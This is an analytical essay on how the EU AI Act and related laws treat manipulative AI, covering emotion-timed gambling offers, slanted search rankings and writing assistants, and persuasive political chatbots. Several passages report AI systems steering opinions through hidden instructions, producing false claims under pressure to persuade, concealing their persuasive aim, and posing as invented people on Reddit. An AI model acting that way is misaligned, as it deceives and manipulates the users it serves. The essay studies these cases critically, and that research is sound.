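A gambling company could use the same technique with more serious results. Its system detects that a customer has lost EUR 600 in an hour, made three deposits in quick succession and then closed the app. The system has learned that people in this position often return if the casino contacts them within ten minutes, so it sends a EUR 50 free bet. The customer reopens the app and loses EUR 9,000 by morning.

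The customer knows that the free bet is an advertisement, but he does not know why it arrived at that moment. The system used signs of his distress to time the offer, and sent it just after he had decided to stop. If the company had sent everyone the same bonus on Friday afternoon, he and an authority could both have considered it ordinary marketing.

That decision makes the causal link easier to prove than in the clothes shop. The casino can still argue that a problem gambler would have come back anyway, perhaps an hour later, but it may have records of similar customers who received no message. If 20% of them returned the same night, compared with 60% of those who received the free bet, the message probably caused two out of every three returns in the second group.

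The harm is also clearer, because the gambler is left with nothing, while a compulsive buyer can sometimes return or sell the clothes she bought. The casino could not plausibly claim ignorance either, since rapid deposits after heavy losses are a familiar warning sign of problem gambling. A company that can detect this sign to send a bonus could also use it to suggest a break. This version of emotion-timed selling comes closest to meeting every condition of the ban. An authority could already prove the technique, so it would matter less whether the customer's condition also counts as a disability under Article 5(1)(b).

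### Laws that require no significant harm

Other EU laws apply to manipulative selling without the AI Act's threshold of significant harm, so they suit the EUR 12 case better.

| | The AI Act's ban | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Traders selling to consumers | Online platforms | Traders with an online interface for consumers |
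| What an authority must show | A banned technique, a distorted decision and harm | An unfair practice likely to distort decisions | An interface that deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs free choice | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort economic behaviour |
| Significant harm | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Status | In force | In force, but the proposal would repeal it | In force | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

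Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers large online marketplaces, but it has a wide exception for practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. A platform that manipulates consumers into buying something will usually fall under the directive, so Article 25 usually won't apply.

The Digital Fairness Act would close this gap. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that any breach of the act's new digital rules would automatically count as unfair. The European Commission could investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes these fines to a separate enforcement reform, on which the Commission's new powers depend. The rules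 would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, but Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it.

The proposal also includes a blacklist of ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal's examples are fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated refusals. An inspector can check a screen against such a list, but the screen doesn't show whether an offer was timed to a shopper's emotions. For that, an authority would more likely have to rely on the general prohibition in Article 10. It could argue that a shop "operates" its interface manipulatively by choosing when to show an offer. The wording allows this, but a shop would no doubt reply that the rule covers the design of screens, not the timing of advertisements.

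To address compulsive use, Article 17 of the proposal would mostly require companies to let people turn off features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the opt-out approach to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves by making one tiresome choice after another. This criticism applies especially to compulsive buyers, because people who find it hard to stop benefit least from an off switch.

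In gambling-like games, the proposal would protect children much more firmly than adults. It would ban selling minors loot boxes, which are virtual packages with unknown contents, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Virtual currencies would be off by default for minors, and a parent would have to approve them. For adults, traders would have to state the real-money price of items sold for virtual currency. That would help people who have lost track of their spending, but it wouldn't stop traders from carefully timing their offers.

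### What happened to the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The Digital Fairness Act was supposed to deal with this kind of selling. In September 2024 the President of the European Commission asked the commissioner responsible to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes", and the Commission repeats the request at the start of the proposal. The public consultation in July 2025 specifically mentioned advertising that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or "negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

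As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted, Article 12 omits the general ban that the impact assessment favoured and protects adults only against targeting based on sensitive data. A shop that used a diagnosis of depression to choose its advertisements would be using sensitive health data, but a shop that used fast scrolling at two in the morning could argue that this data was not sensitive.

Article 13, on personalised prices, would prohibit a trader from using profiling to set prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. This rule has two weaknesses. The system in the Commission's example need not change any price, because it can choose a more expensive product instead. Traders also would not have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. A shop that scored its customers for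 compulsive buying would probably know enough to be liable, but a shop whose software only maximised revenue could say it had never checked whether its customers were vulnerable.

The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies had opposed new rules of this kind, telling the consultation that existing law already covered the harms. It grants their argument some "surface appeal". The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, warned that protecting consumers by categories such as age or health would duplicate data protection law and the Digital Services Act. The overlap is real for health data but much smaller for moods that a shop infers from ordinary clicks. Those laws also mainly regulate how data is used, not whether a sale was fair.

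Critics on the other side think the Commission gave up too much. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), complains that the proposal leaves consumers unprotected against online tracking and the trade in personal data. Without the tracking, a shop would have fewer signals for inferring a customer's mood. Before the Commission published its text, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, had proposed that the law state that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. That rule would suit emotional timing well, because an authority could focus on how the shop treated its customer without having to find a fault in the interface.

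A shop that exploited vulnerable adults could still break the proposal's general rules. Article 5(3) would extend the definition of vulnerability beyond age, disability and credulity to "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the change, but "of such gravity" sets a high threshold. A compulsive buyer already deep in debt could probably meet it, but someone who bought a EUR 200 jacket at two in the morning after a miserable day probably could not, even though the shop had been waiting for her to have a bad day.

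## Rankings and writing suggestions that shift votes unnoticed

A search engine can favour a candidate by listing flattering pages first, and a writing assistant can do so by suggesting slanted endings to people's sentences. Both appear to work as usual, so users have no reason to think the tools are influencing their vote. A compulsive buyer manipulated by a shop loses money, but a voter who changes sides loses none and may never regret the choice, so the ban's requirement of significant harm is much harder to apply to elections than to sales.

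### How the order of search results changes preferences

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported the best-known experiments on rankings in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), which Epstein (2023) later attached to testimony for the US Senate. They began with three experiments in San Diego, each with 102 people. They used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott to find participants without a firm preference. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and then voted again.

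Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither. In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the slant by moving a page that favoured the other candidate near the top. They repeated the third experiment online with 2,100 Americans. They then tested 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 election, using rankings that each favoured one of three actual candidates.

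| Experiment | People who saw a slanted ranking | Favoured candidate's supporters, before and after | Growth in supporters | Net gain per 100 people | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22 | 75% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 28 | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16 | 100% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 19 | 91.4% |
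| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 4 | 99.5% |

Epstein and Robertson call the growth in supporters "vote manipulation power". The share of voters who changed sides is much smaller. In the American online experiment, growth of 37.1% meant a net gain of 19 people in every 100.

The Indian result of 10.6% is the best guide to a real election, because the participants knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a campaign. Epstein and Robertson also give a figure of 19.8% for India, but it overstates the effect because it leaves out 56 people who moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured.

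The figures on awareness are less certain. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, then looked for signs of awareness in their written comments, so someone who noticed the slant but didn't mind it would count as unaware. In the American online experiment, the favoured candidate's support grew by 45.0% among the 120 people who showed awareness and by 36.3% among the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that noticing a slant protects people from it.

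Order matters because people open the top results more often and spend longer reading them. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a later paper in the same series, attributes this to habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer is reliably at the top, so people learn to trust the top results even for questions with no single correct answer.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes an independent test in which participants gave an opinion, saw up to ten results in either the most or the least slanted order, and gave their opinion again. The slant predicted how far opinions moved only when people clicked through to an article, so a ranking seems to work mainly by changing what people read. Placing a slanted answer above the results seems to add little. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022),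 support for the favoured candidate grew by 44.1% with a slanted ranking alone and by 48.7% with an answer box as well, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The effect extends beyond candidates. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. Support for the favoured view grew by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. In the artificial intelligence experiment, which did not disguise the slant, 38.2% of people noticed it. Epstein and Li call their work a close replication, but it came from the same institute and used the same mock search engine, so it is weaker confirmation than a full replication by another team would be.

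### From the laboratory to real elections

Epstein and Robertson use a simple formula to estimate the largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

In this formula, i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is the growth in supporters. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and VMP is 25%, then W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2% of the vote. The formula applies when two candidates have equal support among undecided voters. In that case, 25% growth means one in eight undecided voters switches sides, and each switch moves the margin by two votes. With the Indian VMP of 10.6%, W falls to about 0.8%.

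Even the lower estimate assumes that every undecided voter with internet access uses the slanted search engine and that the effect lasts until polling day. The experiments measured preferences straight after a single search, whereas real voters also hear from rival campaigns, journalists and friends before they vote. But voters may also search many times, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly slanted content can cause increasingly large shifts.

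In an article for ProMarket, Epstein goes much further, writing that Google has "likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. Experiments on a mock search engine cannot establish this, because they show only what a slanted ranking could do. The claim also requires that Google's real rankings favoured one side strongly enough to change the winner. According to the 2015 paper, nearly 25% of national elections have margins under 3%. Epstein seems to assume that Google's rankings decided all the elections they could have decided.

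Outsiders would struggle to prove or disprove the claim because, as Epstein and Li point out, a search engine generates new results for each user and leaves no public record of what voters saw.

### Writing assistants that lean one way

A writing assistant's suggestion appears inside the user's half-finished sentence, so it hardly looks like someone else's argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. Participants could accept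 a suggestion word by word, request a new one or keep typing.

People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the view its suggestions favored. Convenience explains only part of this. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still tended to favor that view.

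Their opinions changed too. In a survey soon after the writing task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small effects. Jakesch and colleagues had chosen a strong slant, and they measured opinions only once.

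Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Among people whose own views matched the assistant's, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose views it contradicted, 30% disagreed, while more than half still found it balanced. This second group was also less likely to think that the assistant had affected their argument (about 20%, compared with 34% of those who already agreed with it).

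Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, took part in a follow-up that appeared in March 2026. It covered standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Users' attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The slanted assistant shifted attitudes more than a plain list of the same side's arguments did. Attitudes also shifted among the about 30% of users who accepted no suggestions.

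*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. When people write with an opinionated assistant, they stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and developing the ones it suggests. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still spent time thinking about it, and may have lost the thought it interrupted.

### From one writer to a whole network

A slanted assistant can also affect people who never use it, because they read what its users write. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help, and asked 11,091 others to judge the writers. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated. Many writers objected to such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about the distortions. Additional readers found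 AI writing more persuasive when the AI distorted more.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied what might happen as such texts circulate. They told nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics while keeping the original meaning, but the models tended to push opinions in a consistent direction. One of Google's models, for instance, made posts more favourable towards every topic except atheism.

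The researchers then built a mathematical model of a social network in which each opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they see from their contacts, with weight 1 − λ. A higher λ means a more stubborn person. In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν before anyone else sees it, which moves the opinion part of the way towards ν, the opinion the AI treats as neutral.

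If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of a single round of edits multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. One round of edits moves the average by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.03. The multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so the average ends up near 0.59. The shift grows because people partly adopt the slanted opinions they read, and the AI then slants their next posts too.

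In simulations on real Twitter connections, with 60% of users relying on the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round of edits. That is the largest result across many settings, and the opinions were simulated. The simulations also assume that the AI edits everything its users post, which few real users would allow.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which uses the chatbot Grok to add context to a post. They ran X's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. Grok's statements supported the first group of posts 35% of the time and the second group more than half the time. The researchers traced the imbalance to an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed it, the slant was no longer statistically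 significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one topic, but the result suggests that a single line of instructions can create a political slant. An investigator could use such a line as evidence much more easily than thousands of slightly altered posts.

### Whether the influence distorts a decision

Voters can see every search result and suggestion, but they don't know how the system chose them or whether the company meant them to help a candidate. This influence fits the broad definition of subliminal influence but not the narrow one.

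A company that deliberately favours a candidate is also using a purposefully manipulative technique. Jakesch and colleagues warn that language models may also acquire a slant without anyone intending it, which is harder to classify. The provider could call the manipulation incidental, but that defence would weaken once its own tests had revealed the slant. The European Commission is less willing to excuse accidental false information in elections, and the same reasoning could apply to accidental slants.

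The Commission's account of impaired decision-making in paragraph 78 includes "opinion- and belief-formation", but Article 5(1)(a) still requires a decision. A vote is plainly a decision, while a person who comes to view social media more favourably after writing a post has changed an opinion without necessarily deciding anything.

The company could argue that its search engine did not appreciably impair anyone's ability to decide, since every page remained available to anyone who scrolled down. An authority could answer that people seldom scroll down, and that the company knows this. The authority would find the average-person standard harder to meet, because the experiments suggest that even most undecided voters would not change sides. If the ranking were tailored to individuals, the authority could more easily justify considering specific voters instead of the average person.

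### Whether a changed vote is significant harm

There is a good textual argument for counting covertly changed votes as harm. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "significant harm" without limiting it to certain types. Recital 29 introduces health and financial interests with the words "in particular", and the European Commission writes in paragraph 86 that the main types of harm "include" physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, so neither list appears to be exhaustive. Recital 28 condemns manipulative AI practices because they contradict the EU's values, which include democracy.

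The article also covers harm to a "group of persons", and an electorate is a group. If covert influence decides an election, the electorate gets a government it would not otherwise have chosen, usually for several years. Under paragraph 92, long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant.

The guidelines as a whole support the opposite reading, because they treat societal harm only as an addition to the four main types and require significant effects on individuals. Paragraph 120, on the separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, gives the example of a chatbot that polarises society through misinformation or hate speech. Even there, the Commission also mentions violence, injuries and deaths. A person who votes for a different candidate suffers no comparable harm. Recital 28 can also be read as explaining why the legislators banned certain practices, without defining the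 harm that each ban requires.

The harm is also difficult to identify. If the harm is that people voted differently from how they would have voted freely, the harm requirement adds nothing to the condition of material distortion. If the harm is that the worse candidate won, an authority would have to judge which candidate was worse, and no regulator should have that power.

One solution would be for an authority to find harm only when covert influence was large enough to change the winner, whoever that was. This would keep the two conditions separate and the authority neutral. But the same ranking could then be illegal in a close race and lawful in a landslide, and the company might not know in advance how close the race would be. The words "reasonably likely" would help, since they would let an authority rely on opinion polls before the vote.

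An authority that follows the guidelines would probably not treat changed votes alone as significant harm. The Court of Justice could take a broader view, and would have the most reason to if evidence showed that a hidden technique had changed an election result.

### Forty thousand votes and no identifiable victim

Suppose two million voters use a search engine that secretly favours candidate B, and one in fifty of them switches from candidate A to B. A loses 40,000 votes and B gains 40,000, so the margin moves by 80,000. In an election with five million votes, that could turn a 2,530,000 to 2,470,000 win for A into a 2,510,000 to 2,490,000 win for B.

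One in fifty is a high rate to assume. If 10% of the users are undecided, one in five of those 200,000 people would have to switch, which is close to the net gain in the American online experiment. At the Indian rate, only about 7,000 would switch, so the margin would move by about 14,000 and A would still win.

Nobody can identify the 40,000 voters, because the ballot is secret and most users who voted for B would have done so anyway. But an authority might be able to prove an effect on the group. For example, if the company had first introduced the new ranking in randomly chosen districts, the authority could compare B's share of the vote in those districts with its share in the rest. Article 5(1)(a) covers distorted behaviour by a group, so the authority should not need to name anyone to prove distortion.

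To find harm, however, the Commission wants significant effects on individuals. The election resembles the shop that led a million customers to overspend by EUR 12 each, but each customer's loss stays small no matter how many others lose money. In the election, any 30,001 switched votes are enough to change the government, which affects everyone in the country. The words "group of persons" therefore give an authority a better argument in the election case than in the shop case.

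### What other laws require

Point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. It excludes tools whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

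The classification suggests that the legislators did not regard all AI influence on voters as unacceptable. A system with this classification is still unlawful if it also meets the conditions of the ban. The word "intended" is the main weakness of point 8(b), because a company that secretly slants its search results is unlikely to declare that purpose. A campaign tool openly built to win votes is easier to classify than a general-purpose assistant with a hidden slant.

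The Political Advertising Regulation (EU 2024/900) has applied since October 2025. As the European Commission explains in paragraph 142 of the guidelines, it requires political advertisements to be identifiable and to carry information about any targeting techniques, including the use of AI. Advertisers may target people online only with personal data they collected from those people, and only with their explicit consent. The regulation prohibits profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, and targeting people who are at least one year below voting age.

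These rules could apply if a party paid a search engine to put favourable pages first without telling users. They fit less well if the search company slants its own results. An accidental slant in a writing assistant is not advertising in the ordinary sense.

The Digital Services Act is a better fit for search engines. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, which could help fill the gap in evidence about real rankings. An authority does not have to show that any voter suffered significant harm. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025, *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*). But the duties cover AI within large platforms and search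 engines, so they may not apply to a separate writing assistant.

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that EU law has a "severe accountability gap", because it is legal for a model to slant its users' posts. They argue that point 8(b) does not apply without an intention to influence voting, and that biased text is unlikely to count as a systemic risk under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act. The duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest is also unlikely to cover ordinary users' posts. Even if it did, a label would show only that AI had helped write the text, not how AI had slanted it.

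They are largely right about accidental slants, but their reading of the Digital Services Act seems too narrow. They doubt that biased text qualifies as a systemic risk partly because it need not be false or misleading, yet the Act covers negative effects on civic discourse and elections whether or not the content is false. Proving such effects is harder, since their evidence of amplification comes from simulations. They also describe the AI Act as "not yet in force", although it entered into force in 2024, and they do not discuss the ban in Article 5(1)(a). That ban could cover a deliberate slant that was likely to change an election result, but only if a court accepted the changed result as significant harm.

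Kuenzler and Schmid argue that the EU did not design any of its current frameworks with language models' influence on voting decisions in mind. That overlooks point 8(b), which refers to voting behaviour and can cover language models. Their criticism is stronger for a general-purpose assistant not built for politics, which might make millions of people slightly more favourable to one party's policies without ever mentioning a candidate.

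## Chatbots that argue politics openly or under a false identity

Voters can see and answer a chatbot's arguments for a candidate, but its aim may be hidden and its identity may be false. Experiments since 2025 have covered chatbots that argue openly, chatbots with a hidden aim, and chatbots posing as invented people.

### Voters who knew they were talking to an AI

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots during three national election campaigns (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). Two months before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned more than 2,300 people to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely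 Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They compare the effect with that of political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' influence, because people can feel warmer towards a candidate without changing their vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

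Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes chatbots persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, which counts against the common fear that AI persuades mainly by finding personal weaknesses. In a follow-up with one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

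### More facts, and more false ones

Across all conversations, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

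The false claims seem to be a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

A campaign that orders its chatbot to pile up facts, and knows from testing that more than a third will be wrong, could hardly pass the errors off as accidental hallucinations. An authority could therefore probably show that the technique is deceptive, which is one condition of the ban. It would have more trouble with another condition, that the technique changed voters' decisions, because the campaign could reply that voters responded to the amount of information and would have decided the same way without the errors.

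### From opinions to actions

The ban applies only to manipulation that distorts people's decisions, but most of these experiments measured opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

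The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An authority that surveyed voters' opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that gets sympathisers to act. Still, someone who signs a petition for a cause they already favour has not obviously lost the ability to make an informed decision.

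Another follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were allowed to choose the issues and prepare. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters they had coached disappeared.

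Voters can't check 294 words of statistics as fast as a chatbot writes them, even if they know who is arguing and why. This puts them at a disadvantage, but they can stop reading and look things up, so the chatbot's influence is much weaker than the irresistible influence that recital 29 describes.

### A known chatbot with a hidden aim

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use an AI assistant for everyday tasks. The voters knew the assistant was a machine but could not see its political instructions. After four weeks, one group's assistant began to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

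Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of USD 1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

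The assistant had few opportunities to persuade users covertly. Four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic of the economy, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to bring it up. This doesn't fully explain the small effect, since the estimated effect on users who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open-persuasion group. Even so, users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

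A company that wants to stay unnoticed for weeks therefore cannot say very much. It might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues measured if it trained the model for persuasion or pushed harder. Their participants also knew they were in a study. An authority could hardly show from the measured effect alone that the assistant appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide. The written instruction would be better evidence, as with Grok's instructions, but only of the objective.

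### The bots on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users had not agreed to take part. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 AI-written comments. According to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the comments came from dozens of accounts, and the researchers read them before posting.

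The bots claimed false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. BGR reported that the researchers also used a model to infer traits such as age, gender and political orientation from members' Reddit histories, and tailored arguments to them.

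Members of the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that AI comments were "three to six times more persuasive" than human ones. That comparison is weak because the human comments came from whoever happened to reply, so they may have differed from the bots' comments in timing, length and choice of post. It also doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the sympathy and authority that the bots gained by posing as a survivor and a counsellor.

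The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. They complained to the university and demanded that the results not be published. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the topic's importance justified doing so, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The university stood by its approval of the study and gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers later decided not to publish.

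The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025, and only the last weeks of the experiment came after that date. The university might also have invoked the Act's exemption for scientific research, but a political campaign that used the same method today could not claim that exemption.

### What each experiment hid

| | Lin and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Velez and colleagues | Zurich bots |
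|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| How it works | Mostly open | Partly hidden | Hidden: the assistant waits for an opening | Hidden: the bots use inferred traits |
| Aim | Known | Not stated by the model | Hidden | Partly hidden |
| Who or what is behind it | A declared AI | A declared AI | A declared AI with secret instructions | AI posing as human beings |

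The 2025 experiments differed in how open they were about trying to persuade participants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reused the most effective instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues, which reportedly included a requirement that the model not reveal its goal of persuading. Participants could guess the goal from the one-sided arguments, but they may not have been told.

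Members of r/changemyview go there to have their views challenged, so they expected commenters to try to persuade them. They did not know that they were in an experiment, that software had profiled them, or that the person confiding in them did not exist.

### Whether a sound argument can deceive

Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line. A campaign's bot joins the local forum, posing as a retired bus driver, and correctly quotes the construction cost from the council's budget. Anyone can look up the figure, so readers don't have to trust a bus driver to believe it. The bot then writes that "his" buses broke down every week for thirty years, which is a reason to support the tram only if the driver exists.

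Both comments come with false information about the speaker, so both could involve a deceptive technique. Paragraph 82 of the guidelines, on how to recognise an objective to distort behaviour, deals with impersonation. That objective is easy to infer here, because whoever gave the bot a thirty-year career did so deliberately.

The comments affect the voter's decision differently. A reader who changes sides because of the budget figure would probably have done the same if a declared chatbot had quoted it. Waldron describes an experiment in which AI arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments themselves caused the change. The story about the breakdowns is invented, and a voter who relies on it is worse informed than before.

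The budget comment therefore deceives readers about its source but persuades them for an honest reason. It doesn't fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, which requires transparency, but the ban doesn't cover it either unless it distorts a decision.

That answer changes if the campaign runs forty such accounts. Each may make a sound argument, but a reader will conclude that forty neighbours support the tram. That false impression of local opinion can sway people who never check the budget, so the number of concealed chatbots can matter more than the quality of their arguments. Even then, an authority would have to show significant harm, and it is doubtful that a changed vote alone would qualify.

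People may also object to debating a machine that poses as a person even if it never changes their minds. Members of r/changemyview had agreed to argue with each other, but they did not get to choose whether to argue with bots. This wrong alone does not fall under the ban, but Article 50 partly covers it.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 contains the Act's transparency duties. They do not depend on distorted behaviour or harm.

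| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 | It is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, with some extra time until 2 December 2026 | The AI only assists with standard editing |
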